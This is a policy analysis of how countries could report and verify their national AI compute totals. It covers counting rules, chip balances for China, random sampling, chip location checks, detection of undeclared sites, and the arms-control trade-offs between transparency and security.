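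Some of China's compute also sits idle, but a total based on peak speed counts it in full. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) reports that the load on AI computing centers varies widely, and says those built by local governments and state-owned investors in particular need to deliver more value. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) attributes the idle capacity to incompatible hardware in different regions, slow network links and a poor match between supply and demand.

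Chips need fast connections to train a large model together. According to CAICT's 2025 study, training a large general model from scratch takes a high-end cluster of about 10,000 chips, while centers with a few hundred petaflop/s, equal to a few hundred H100s, are enough to run models or train small ones. A country with a million H100e spread across small centers could serve many users but would struggle to train a leading model.

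States could address this by adding one line to a declaration for the compute in clusters of at least 10,000 chips. That would not reveal any locations. China already publishes a similar figure. Its National Data Administration counted 42 such clusters at the end of 2025, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026). Those clusters must contain at least 420,000 chips in total, but the count does not include their speed.

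**Chips in storage.** Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, but only an estimated 12 to 16 million were running. The estimate depends on how long installation takes. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, put its own delay at about three months in May 2025 and at weeks by the end of the year. The owner of a stored chip could therefore have it running before the next quarterly report.

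A national total depends on whether it counts compute by location, owner or user. Cloud companies own almost all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. MIIT's plan encourages Chinese companies to build computing facilities abroad, especially in countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. As they build more there, a count of chips on Chinese soil will leave out more of their compute.

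Renting can also give developers different degrees of control over chips. A developer that rents a whole data center can usually decide what runs there. But Epoch AI points out that when a cloud company sells access to a developer's models from its own data centers, the developer may be unable to switch those chips to research. Governments would need to decide whether to count such chips as rented by the developer.

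### One invented country, seven totals

Suppose a country has the following chips, measured by their peak 16-bit speed:

- 1 million H100e that its companies own and run at home, including 600,000 in clusters of at least 10,000 chips;
- 200,000 H100e at home that foreign companies own and use;
- 300,000 H100e that its companies keep in warehouses at home;
- 100,000 H100e that its companies own and use abroad;
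- 700,000 H100e that its companies rent abroad.

The first million includes 400,000 H100e of domestic chips, which run no faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. In training, these chips reach 30% of their peak speed, while all the other chips reach 40%, as an H100 does.

| Counting rule | Total in H100e |
|---|---|
| Its companies' large clusters at home | 600,000 |
| All chips installed at home, by peak 8-bit speed | 1.0 million |
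| All chips installed at home, by usable speed in training | 1.1 million |
| All chips installed at home, by peak 16-bit speed | 1.2 million |
| Everything its companies own, at home or abroad | 1.4 million |
| All chips at home, including those in storage | 1.5 million |
| Everything its companies own or rent, anywhere | 2.1 million |

The highest total is 3.5 times the lowest, though all of them are calculated honestly. The 8-bit row is lower because an H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while the domestic chips run no faster, so each domestic chip counts for half as many H100s. The same switch would raise the total in exaflop/s from about 1,190 to 1,980. If the country reported exaflop/s without naming the format, its compute could appear to have grown by two-thirds even if it had bought no chips.

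The best counting rule depends on the reader's purpose. A rival worried about a sudden crisis would probably care most about the 1.5 million H100e on the country's territory, because foreign governments could cut off the chips it rents abroad and it could seize the foreign-owned chips at home. A rival worried about a long commercial race should look at the 2.1 million. If the declaration lists location, ownership, storage and rental on separate lines, as the specimen form does, each reader can add up the lines that matter to them.

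Both states would have to use the same counting rules. If China counted by location and the United States by ownership, an American-owned data center in China would appear in both totals, and a Chinese company's chips in Malaysia would appear in neither.

### How quickly a total goes out of date

If a country's stock grows by a factor of g each year, then after a given number of months:

true stock ÷ reported stock = g^(months ÷ 12)

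Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, the actual stock would be 1.1 times the reported figure after one month, 1.3 times after three months and 1.7 times after six.

China's official figures let us test this on a real country. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 exaflop/s for June 2025. The table's September 2025 figure is calculated backwards from the 146% annual growth that the ministry reported a year later.

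| End of | Official figure (exaflop/s) | H100e | Growth in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million | – |
| September 2025 | About 1,050 | 1.1 million | 34% |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million | 18% |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million | 16% |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million | 19% |

By March 2026, the September 2025 figure was too low by a factor of 1.8, and by September the March figure was too low by a factor of 1.4. The errors differed even though the delay was six months in both cases, so a standard growth rate can't reliably correct an old total.

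Part of the 51% jump in the last quarter of 2025 may be due to a change in what officials counted, because the December figure comes from the National Data Administration and the others from the industry ministry or an industry conference. Chinese companies may also have installed an unusually large number of chips. The specimen form would help distinguish between these explanations, because it lists the chips added and retired since the last report.

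Forecasts cannot replace regular reports. Tao cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that China would have 1,037 exaflop/s at the end of 2025 and 2,782 in 2028. By September 2026 the official figure had already reached 93% of the forecast for 2028, although IDC and the ministry may have counted differently.

The ministry announced its March and September figures about three weeks after each quarter ended. With that delay, a quarterly figure is nearly four months old when the next one replaces it. By then, it would be about 30% too low if the stock were tripling every year, or about 20% too low if it were growing at China's average rate in the first nine months of 2026.

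Different reporting dates can also distort a comparison. Suppose one country has 10 million H100e in December and another has 2 million, and both stocks triple every year. If the larger country reports its December total and the smaller one reports about 3.5 million for the following June, a lead of five to one will look like less than three to one.

### Why a total is a poor guide to capability

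Even a perfect, up-to-date total might not show how good a country's AI is. DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in 2025, suggests that an important model can need only a small share of a national stock. Training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which a cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed could do in 12 days. Such a cluster would be about 0.5% of the stock that China reported in March 2026. DeepSeek's success depended on what its researchers did with the chips, which a reported total would not have shown.

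An American official relying on compute totals would also have expected a much longer lead in AI models than the country had. If compute stocks triple every year, a country with a fifth of its rival's compute is about 18 months behind, and one with a tenth is about 25 months behind. China has roughly a tenth to a fifth of America's compute, yet its models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months. This may be partly because a follower can learn from the leader's published work and copy its products, which makes catching up cheaper than leading.

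A total also includes much compute that the leading developers do not use. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' models.

Owners can change this division quickly. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. The deal moved a large amount of compute from one leading developer to another without changing America's total.

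### What a total can rule out

Because chips can change hands so easily, the total is useful as an upper limit. It includes the compute that a government could take from advertisers and video services in an emergency, which an estimate of what today's AI developers use would miss. The most computation a country could put into a training run is:

peak speed of its stock × share of peak achieved × length of the run

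At 40% of peak, China's September stock could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. The real limit is much lower, because the chips are spread over many sites and some cannot work together. But even this generous limit is informative when a country's stock is small. A country with 50,000 H100e could perform only about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time, so its rivals could rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP, provided they counted any chips it rented abroad and it had no large hidden reserve.

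The limit applies to computation, and it restricts what the resulting model can do less as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, as it once did on the ImageNet test, then 18 months from now the country with 50,000 H100e could achieve what would take 200,000 H100e today.

A total may become a better guide to capability if the leading developers take a larger share of it. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Compute would then be harder to obtain, and a country's total would better indicate how large its best models could be. China's leading developers may hold a different share, which outsiders would have to estimate separately.

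A series of totals could also provide some warning. If China's stock kept growing by 16 to 19% a quarter and then grew by 50% in one quarter, American officials could ask Beijing whether it had found a new supply of chips, brought stored ones into use or changed its counting rules.

Reporting national totals would give other states warning of a secret project only if it were very large. China's reported stock grew by about 410,000 H100 equivalents between June and September 2026. A new cluster the size of Colossus 1 would fit within an ordinary quarter's growth, so a state could build one for a secret project and truthfully report a total that didn't look unusual.

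## How a declared total could be checked

To check a rival's compute total, a government has to confirm that the declaration is correct and, much harder, that it is complete.

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of AI agreements into four tasks: confirming that developers used their chips as they said, that this use obeyed the rules, that the same data centers weren't used for anything else, and that no hidden data centers exist. A national total doesn't cover how chips are used, so checking it requires only counting the declared chips and searching for hidden ones. This is far easier than checking most of the agreements researchers have studied. But a state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be discovered. If inspectors would catch a false entry in a list of chips 95% of the time, but chips missing from the list only 20% of the time, a dishonest state will leave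 chips off the list, and inspectors will catch it only 20% of the time.

### The chip balance

The chip balance tests completeness on paper, using two sums:

expected stock = opening stock + made + imported − exported − retired

unexplained chips = expected stock − declared stock

Suppose a country starts the year with 1 million H100e. Over the year it makes 300,000, imports 200,000, exports 50,000 and scraps 50,000, so it should finish with 1.4 million. If it declares 1.25 million, 150,000 are unexplained. Every figure has to follow the same counting rule, because otherwise chips in storage or abroad will produce a gap even when nobody has hidden anything.

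Counting the chips made starts at the factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, puts the number of plants that make AI chips at fewer than 20 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. A plant that processes 10,000 silicon wafers with 60 chips on each ends up with 300,000 usable chips if half work and 360,000 if 60% do. Inspectors would need the plant's test records to know how many worked, much as the IAEA needed operating records from South Africa's enrichment plant.

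Memory makers can supply a second count of the chips a company has made. A company that received 4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory and uses eight per chip can have finished at most 500,000 chips. If it reports 350,000, it should still have 1.2 million stacks in its warehouses, and inspectors can ask to see them.

Customs records cover imports and exports, but two countries' records of the same trade can differ widely, as Malaysia's and China's do by $3.2 billion for servers. Chip companies' sales records are more precise because a seller knows the model and serial number of each chip, while customs forms describe goods by broad category. But the seller often knows only the first buyer, and Nvidia could not locate many of the chips that the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported.

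Retirements are the easiest term to inflate, because a state could report working chips as scrap. MIRI's rule on certified destruction would guard against this.

### The balance for China

The estimates for China at the end of 2025 fit this formula. They start with the first AI chips the country acquired, so the opening stock is zero. Exports and retirements were probably small, and the table treats them as zero.

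| Term | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China (ChinaTalk) | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Imported legally (ChinaTalk) | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled in (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Expected stock | 2.02 million | Roughly 1.5–3.0 million |

The range in the last row assumes that the three errors are independent. Most of its width comes from the smuggling estimate, which alone has a range of 1.3 million H100e.

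Suppose China had 2.02 million H100e but declared only 1.82 million, hiding 200,000, or about 10% of its compute. American analysts would find 200,000 H100e unaccounted for, but errors in their estimate could easily produce a gap that large even if the declaration were honest. They therefore couldn't tell from the gap whether China was hiding compute.

China's published figure for the end of 2025 equals about 1.6 million H100e, roughly 400,000 less than the central estimate. Hidden chips could explain the difference, but so could an overestimate of smuggling or of Huawei's output, or chips in storage if officials counted only those in use. The figures may also differ because the official one is based on 16-bit speed, while Epoch's estimates use 8-bit speed. Comparing the totals cannot show which explanation is correct, so the gap is not evidence of concealment.

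A Chinese analyst checking an American declaration would face an error of similar size. Epoch's range for Google's TPUs alone is 1.4 million H100e wide. But Google and its supplier Broadcom know the true number, so Washington could remove most of that uncertainty by asking them. By contrast, probably nobody, including the Chinese government, has a complete record of the chips smuggled into China.

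### Why new chips are easier to track

Millions of AI chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, and as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. To register these chips, a government would have to rely on owners coming forward, company records, informants and intelligence.

The factory would record each new chip's serial number when the chip leaves, and every later owner would report the transfer and the new location. These records would continue until the chip is destroyed, and the verifier would check a random sample of them. Baker and colleagues call this chain-of-custody verification and think that users with only a few chips could be exempt. Scher and Thiergart would also track the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and expect that this could prevent secret production for years. They add that highly capable AI might eventually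 find another way to make chips.

Comparing successive declarations also helps. If a country reports 2.6 million H100e in September and 3.1 million in December, the verifier only has to account for the 500,000 added in between. The number of chips smuggled in during 2024 no longer affects that calculation. But a state that hides a reserve before the first declaration and never adds to it will pass every later check of this kind.

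Checking a declared total is particularly awkward for the United States and China because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Some of the most important records are therefore outside both governments' control, and Beijing claims the island as its own territory. Certified records from the manufacturers might be easier to agree on than foreign inspectors in Taiwanese plants.

### Checking a sample

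Inspectors cannot examine millions of chips, but they do not need to. If a share p of the chips on a list are missing, and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

When 5% of the listed chips are missing, 59 checks find a gap with 95% probability, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

| Share of listed chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
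|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The length of the list makes almost no difference, so 59 checks work as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000. At Megaspeed, where Nvidia found fewer than two-thirds of the chips, seven random checks would have had a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip.

If inspectors draw serial numbers from the state's own declaration, they can discover that it claimed chips it does not have, or that someone has moved them, but they cannot find chips the state left off. If they draw the numbers from factory and import records instead, they can test whether the declaration is complete. For a state that left 5% of its new chips off its declaration, about 59 random draws would give inspectors a 95% chance of picking at least one undeclared chip, which the state would then have to explain.

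A state could take part in such a check without handing over a map of its data centers. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describe a tool called a cryptographic commitment. This is a short code that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so that the owner can later disclose the data and prove that nothing has changed. They propose it for records of what chips compute, but it would suit a chip register too:

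1. The state makes one sealed entry for each chip, giving its serial number and location, and hands over all the codes. The number of entries is its declared total.
2. The verifier draws serial numbers at random from factory and import records.
3. For each number drawn, the state opens the matching entry and shows the chip, or proves that it has been exported or destroyed.

The rival would learn the location of a few dozen chips and nothing about the rest.

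The formula assumes that inspectors choose individual chips, but they may find it easier to choose sites. Suppose a state has 20 equal data centers and one of them is empty, so 5% of its declared chips are missing. Inspectors who check 59 chips at three randomly chosen sites have only a 15% chance of visiting the empty one. To reach 95%, they would have to visit 19 of the 20 sites.

If an honest declaration has errors in 1% of its entries because of clerical mistakes or unreported breakdowns, 59 checks will find at least one error about 45% of the time. Two governments would therefore do better to agree on an acceptable error rate. For instance, they could check 300 chips and open an inquiry only if eight or more are missing. With an honest error rate of 1%, this rule would lead to an unnecessary inquiry about 1% of the time. If 5% of the chips were missing, it would fail to trigger an inquiry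 about 2% of the time.

The draw has to be a surprise as well as random. A state with a month's notice can move chips into place before inspectors arrive, so the draw has to come after the declaration and shortly before the check.

### Location checks built into chips

A chip can also report where it is. In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

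greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can look nearer only if someone extracts its key and answers from another device. Using several servers can narrow the chip's position, though only roughly.

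Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated such a check on Nvidia H100s. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 has a suitable key, but they doubt that current chips could protect one from the most capable governments. Baker and colleagues give reasons for that doubt. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high certification, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

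A separate security processor would avoid some of these problems. Technicians could fit it beside an existing chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor can be simple and slow, which makes it easier to secure and manufacture. But somebody has to find the existing chips first.

In September 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that ping-based checks combined with physical inspections were the most practical way to verify a chip's location. It rejected inspections by video or post as less robust. It found the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expected the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warned that the checks have shortcomings that limit their value and have had too little attention. One shortcoming is that a chip has to be online to answer a ping. A chip that doesn't answer may have been smuggled,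 or it may be switched off, in storage or on a secure network with no outside connection.

In a chip balance, these checks would mostly help narrow the estimate of smuggled chips. They would not help with chips designed by Huawei and other Chinese companies, which make up about 45% of China's expected stock, unless the Chinese government required those companies to build in a mechanism that the US government could trust.

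### Where US law stands

No US law yet requires location checks. The main bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists acceptable mechanisms: periodic audits at the buyer's approved site, periodic certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, ping-based checks, and others the Commerce Department may approve.

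The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It would give the department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that any one mechanism would satisfy the bill, and that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection to periodic inspections is sound, because an audit on a predictable date does not produce the random sample that the formula needs.

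Accounts differ on whether the chip industry thinks tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

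*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the bill would probably join the Senate's annual defence bill. In November senators were still considering it, and the final text was due in December. A second bill would pay whistleblowers who report chip smuggling. The Senate passed it in May, according to Senator Warner's office (2026), but it still needed House approval.

Nvidia has meanwhile begun to act on its own. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will now require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software identifies each chip and its location, and already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to the Korean news site inews24 (2026). This is about half a percent of the world's AI chips. Nvidia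 will also keep visiting customers' sites, and plans to apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access to chips worldwide, which could produce better data on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

These measures serve export control, so the information they produce goes to Washington and Nvidia. They could improve America's estimate of China's stock without any agreement. They would not help China check an American total, because the Chip Security Act covers exported chips, not the millions installed in the United States.

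### Finding undeclared sites

A balance can suggest that chips are missing, but it doesn't show where they are. Satellites can reliably find sites that use 10 megawatts or more, enough to run about 10,000 H100e today. That threshold will correspond to more compute each year as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a rise in chip performance per watt of about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 26,000 H100e two years from now.

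One argument for tracking chips rather than data centers is that a state could spread its chips across small sites that are hard to find. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A reserve equivalent to 200,000 H100s would need 40 such sites and 240 megawatts, which a determined state could probably supply without drawing attention. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so a state gives up less by spreading its chips out. If only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, looking for buildings might be enough.

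Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so infrared images can show that a building is using a lot of power. Its cooling equipment is a further clue to its capacity. Neither proves that the building holds AI chips, since over 80% of the electricity that data centers used in 2024 went to other kinds of computing. Power records are better for setting an upper limit on the number of chips. At 1.2 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, a site with a 60-megawatt connection can run at most 50,000 of them. Such records are much less useful for a site that generates its own power, or for a large factory with chips in one of its halls.

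Data centers also need transformers, cooling plant and network equipment, and the companies that sell these keep records. A supplier's files might show that a customer ordered cooling for a building that appears on no list. Baker and colleagues also suggest financial audits and, borrowing from nuclear inspection, visits during construction to check that a declared data center has no hidden rooms. Companies can forge documents, but they need more accomplices to do it.

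Intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted messages and computer intrusions to look for hidden chips without the other state's consent. But their findings are hard to use in public, because an agency that explains how it got them may lose its source, and other governments cannot easily confirm them.

The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of n people has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 1%, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of being reported, and one with 20 people has an 18% chance. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the staff who built and maintained the data centers. A reserve of idle chips would need far fewer people than a new model, and AI that automates engineering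 work will reduce the number further. A state can also choose loyal staff and watch them closely. To counter this, Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, anonymous reporting channels and financial rewards. Nobody knows how well these measures would work in a country that punishes leaks severely.

A challenge inspection is a visit to a suspected undeclared site at short notice. It is the only method that can establish with certainty what is in a particular building. But inspectors need a reason to choose that building, and the host may say that it contains military secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment. If a state refuses entry, its rival can treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, although an honest state may have something else to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest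 responding to unclear evidence first with a request for clarification, then with a focused investigation, and only later with penalties.

These methods are stronger in combination because avoiding one can expose a state to another. For example, a state that builds in an unusual place to hide from satellites may have to hire one of a few specialist firms, whose employees and accounts can then provide evidence.

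### What the three main reports conclude

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They designed the layers for rules on how developers use AI, so some are of little use for checking a total.

| Layer | How it works | Value for checking a total |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a record of everything it runs | High if secure, because a chip could refuse to run without a licence |
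| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Low, because they cover only known sites |
| Sensors | Separate devices measure power use and compare it with declared work | Can expose extra chips at known sites |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Can reveal hidden sites |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Can reveal hidden sites |
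| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the other state | Can reveal hidden sites |

The taps and sensors cannot find hidden chips, so Baker and colleagues pair them with chain-of-custody checks or with servers that stop working without a licence. They conclude that each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, but they don't say when. For now, a capable state could probably defeat the three technical layers. The three that rely on people need little preparation, but their reliability is unknown.

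Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors access can often replace technology, so inspectors with a register, cameras and permission to enter could begin soon. The obstacle is political, since governments would have to treat AI chips almost as seriously as nuclear material.

The Oxford report tests its proposals against pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. It still finds that, after about five years of serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute. Its main design is a neutral data center that both sides build and inspect. Each state would send encrypted records of its computations there, and the center would report only whether the computations followed the rules.

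Harack and colleagues suggest in their Oxford report that the confidential-computing features already in leading chips, which let two parties run a test on data that neither can read, might allow rapid deployment. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break the current versions of these features. This disagreement matters little for checking a compute total, because inspectors can count chips without reading what is on them.

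| Method | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation, no date given | Baker and colleagues |
| Chip register and counts at declared sites | Under a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Joint monitoring of data center entrances | Under two years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Verification devices separate from the chip | Perhaps several months | Harack and colleagues |
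| Location device fitted beside existing chips | One to two years to develop, one more to produce and install | Scher and Thiergart |
| Ping-based location checks | Two to four years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New security features inside chips | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
| Verified rules on what data centers compute | About five years | Harack and colleagues |

The Oxford estimate of several months looks optimistic next to the one to two years that Scher and Thiergart allow for a location device, though the two are not quite comparable because the Oxford figure is a lower limit for simple devices under a focused effort. All these periods start when serious work begins, so the one or two years since the reports came out do not in themselves shorten them. A register and a count, the methods that a national total needs most, are among the quickest to develop.

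### How accurate a regime could become

A few hundred random checks each quarter could keep the error on newly made chips to about 5%, but reducing it to 0.1% would take thousands. Existing chips are harder to check. Based on figures for the end of 2025, China's true stock could exceed the central estimate by about 970,000 H100e, and a register of new chips would not reduce that uncertainty.

The table shows what would happen if reliable tracking of all new chips had begun at that date. It assumes that the stock grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year (China's rate in the first nine months of 2026), that old chips stay in service, and that the two errors are independent.

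| Time since tracking began | Stock (H100e) | Possible undercount | Undercount as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 million | 970,000 | 48% |
| Two years | 7.3 million | 1.0 million | 14% |
| Three years | 13.9 million | 1.1 million | 8% |

An error of 10 to 15% therefore seems plausible within two or three years, if smugglers do not evade the new system as they did the old one. Without factory records and random checks, the error would probably stay several times larger.

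Whether that is good enough depends on what the total is used for. Suppose the United States holds five times China's declared stock. A hidden Chinese reserve equal to 14% of that declared stock would reduce the real ratio to 4.4 to one, which would hardly change American policy. A reserve of 50% would reduce it to 3.3 to one, and a reserve as large as the declared stock would reduce it to 2.5 to one. A regime meant to prevent serious misjudgement of the overall balance might aim to detect reserves larger than a quarter of the declared stock. That threshold would be 500,000 H100e for a declared stock of 2 million and 1.8 million for a stock of 7.3 million. Today's estimates are not precise enough to detect reserves of that size, but estimates based on two years of tracking could be.

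Measured in chips, however, the possible undercount grows slightly, from 970,000 to 1.1 million H100e, because it is a small percentage of a much larger stock. That is enough for three clusters the size of xAI's Colossus 1, or for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips, each large enough to train a model like DeepSeek's R1. To rule out a secret training project, a verifier would have to find reserves as small as 10,000 chips, which would require access to sites and evidence of what the chips were doing.

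## Why a state might refuse to report or report falsely

Factory records, random checks and site visits could make a declared total believable, but only if both governments allow them. Because transparency can compromise security, a government may refuse to report its compute even when it has broken no agreement, or it may report a false figure.

### Why arms control is rare

The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of its output. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals so seldom agree to spend less when both would be better off. They argue that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can prove it is not arming by letting its rival inspect it.

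In their model, state B may arm in secret and state A tries to find out. In each period A either acts against B, by going to war or by arming itself, or offers a peaceful settlement. B then decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to arm. Arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If B arms, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a deal can deter B from cheating if:

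[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is what A and B save by having a deal, which A can offer B as a reward for keeping the deal. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating.

Suppose λ is 20%, S is 20 and k is 2. A must then have at least a 37.5% chance of detecting B's arming if G is 60, and at least a 75% chance if G is 90. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

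The security requirement limits how much monitoring a deal can include. Monitoring also gives state A information that would help it in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point A would do better to exploit that information than to keep the deal. If that point comes when monitoring is good enough to detect arming half the time, a deal is possible when state B's gain from cheating (G) is 60 but not when it is 90. If monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

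Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of monitoring, and warn that a rival may infer more from a report than the state meant to disclose. An exchange of compute totals would not limit compute, so a state should gain less from hiding chips than from cheating on a cap. With G at 20 and the other numbers unchanged, the deal would hold even without detection. But an exchange would also save the two sides less. If S were only 5, A would need a 25% chance of catching B.

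### When the amount is the secret

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to fear for the regime's survival. The United States was trying to organise Saddam Hussein's overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. The Iraqi office that concealed weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, so inspectors who examined it could learn how to get past his guards. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A state's refusal to report compute or admit inspectors would also be weak evidence that it was hiding chips.

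Britain's position between the world wars more closely resembles that of a state asked to report its total compute. In 1932 the Admiralty opposed inspections because they might disclose Britain's stocks of war material, some of which had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". If France had seen how low the stocks were, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies and reporters could follow the work.

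Soviet leaders had a similar worry about missiles. In July 1962 the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, defended a plan in which inspectors would visit a share of Soviet territory equal to the share of weapons given up. Nikita Khrushchev replied that nobody could tell what a 30% cut was without knowing the total. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson concluded that Khrushchev feared the Americans would locate his missiles but probably cared more about hiding his relative weakness. American intelligence had discovered much of that weakness a year earlier.

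These cases suggest that reporting a total can harm a state even if the state names no sites. The total may be the most sensitive figure for a state that is much weaker than its rivals believe.

Coe and Vaynman chose cases to cover different periods and weapons, so the cases do not show how often the trade-off prevents a deal. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending.

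### Where data centers fit

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply two scales to AI that they take from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. When this is hard, inspectors need to see more.
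- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When they use it widely, inspectors are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | How widely used? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Yes | Narrowly | Limits that satellites could check |
| Large ships | Yes | Widely | Limits on warships in 1922 and 1930, without inspectors |
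| Nuclear fuel plants | With difficulty | Narrowly | Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Biotechnology | With difficulty | Widely | A ban on biological weapons, without a standing inspection system |
| AI data centers | With difficulty | Widely | Nothing yet |

Daley puts large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. The clusters are big industrial installations with visible power and cooling equipment, but a single one can do commercial, intelligence and military work. Because of this mix of uses, Katzke and Futerman think controls on AI in general are unlikely to succeed, although they are more hopeful about a ban limited to superintelligence.

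A national total counts chips regardless of their use, so inspectors would only have to tell AI chips from ordinary processors. That makes the task more like counting warships than policing biotechnology. But intelligence agencies may share data centers with commercial users, so an inspector who enters one to count chips may also learn which halls an agency rents. The naval treaties worked without inspectors because outsiders could see the ships, but outsiders cannot see smuggled chips or small clusters.

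### How verification problems feed one another

Daley's main argument is that attempts to solve one verification problem can make another worse:

1. A state restricts the data it provides, because its rival could learn too much from it.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement point to this uncertainty and demand stricter checks.
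4. Stricter checks need more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

AI can speed up this cycle. Better analysis helps a monitor find cheating, but also helps it extract secrets from the same data. A state has to consider what its rival could infer years later by running better systems on stored reports.

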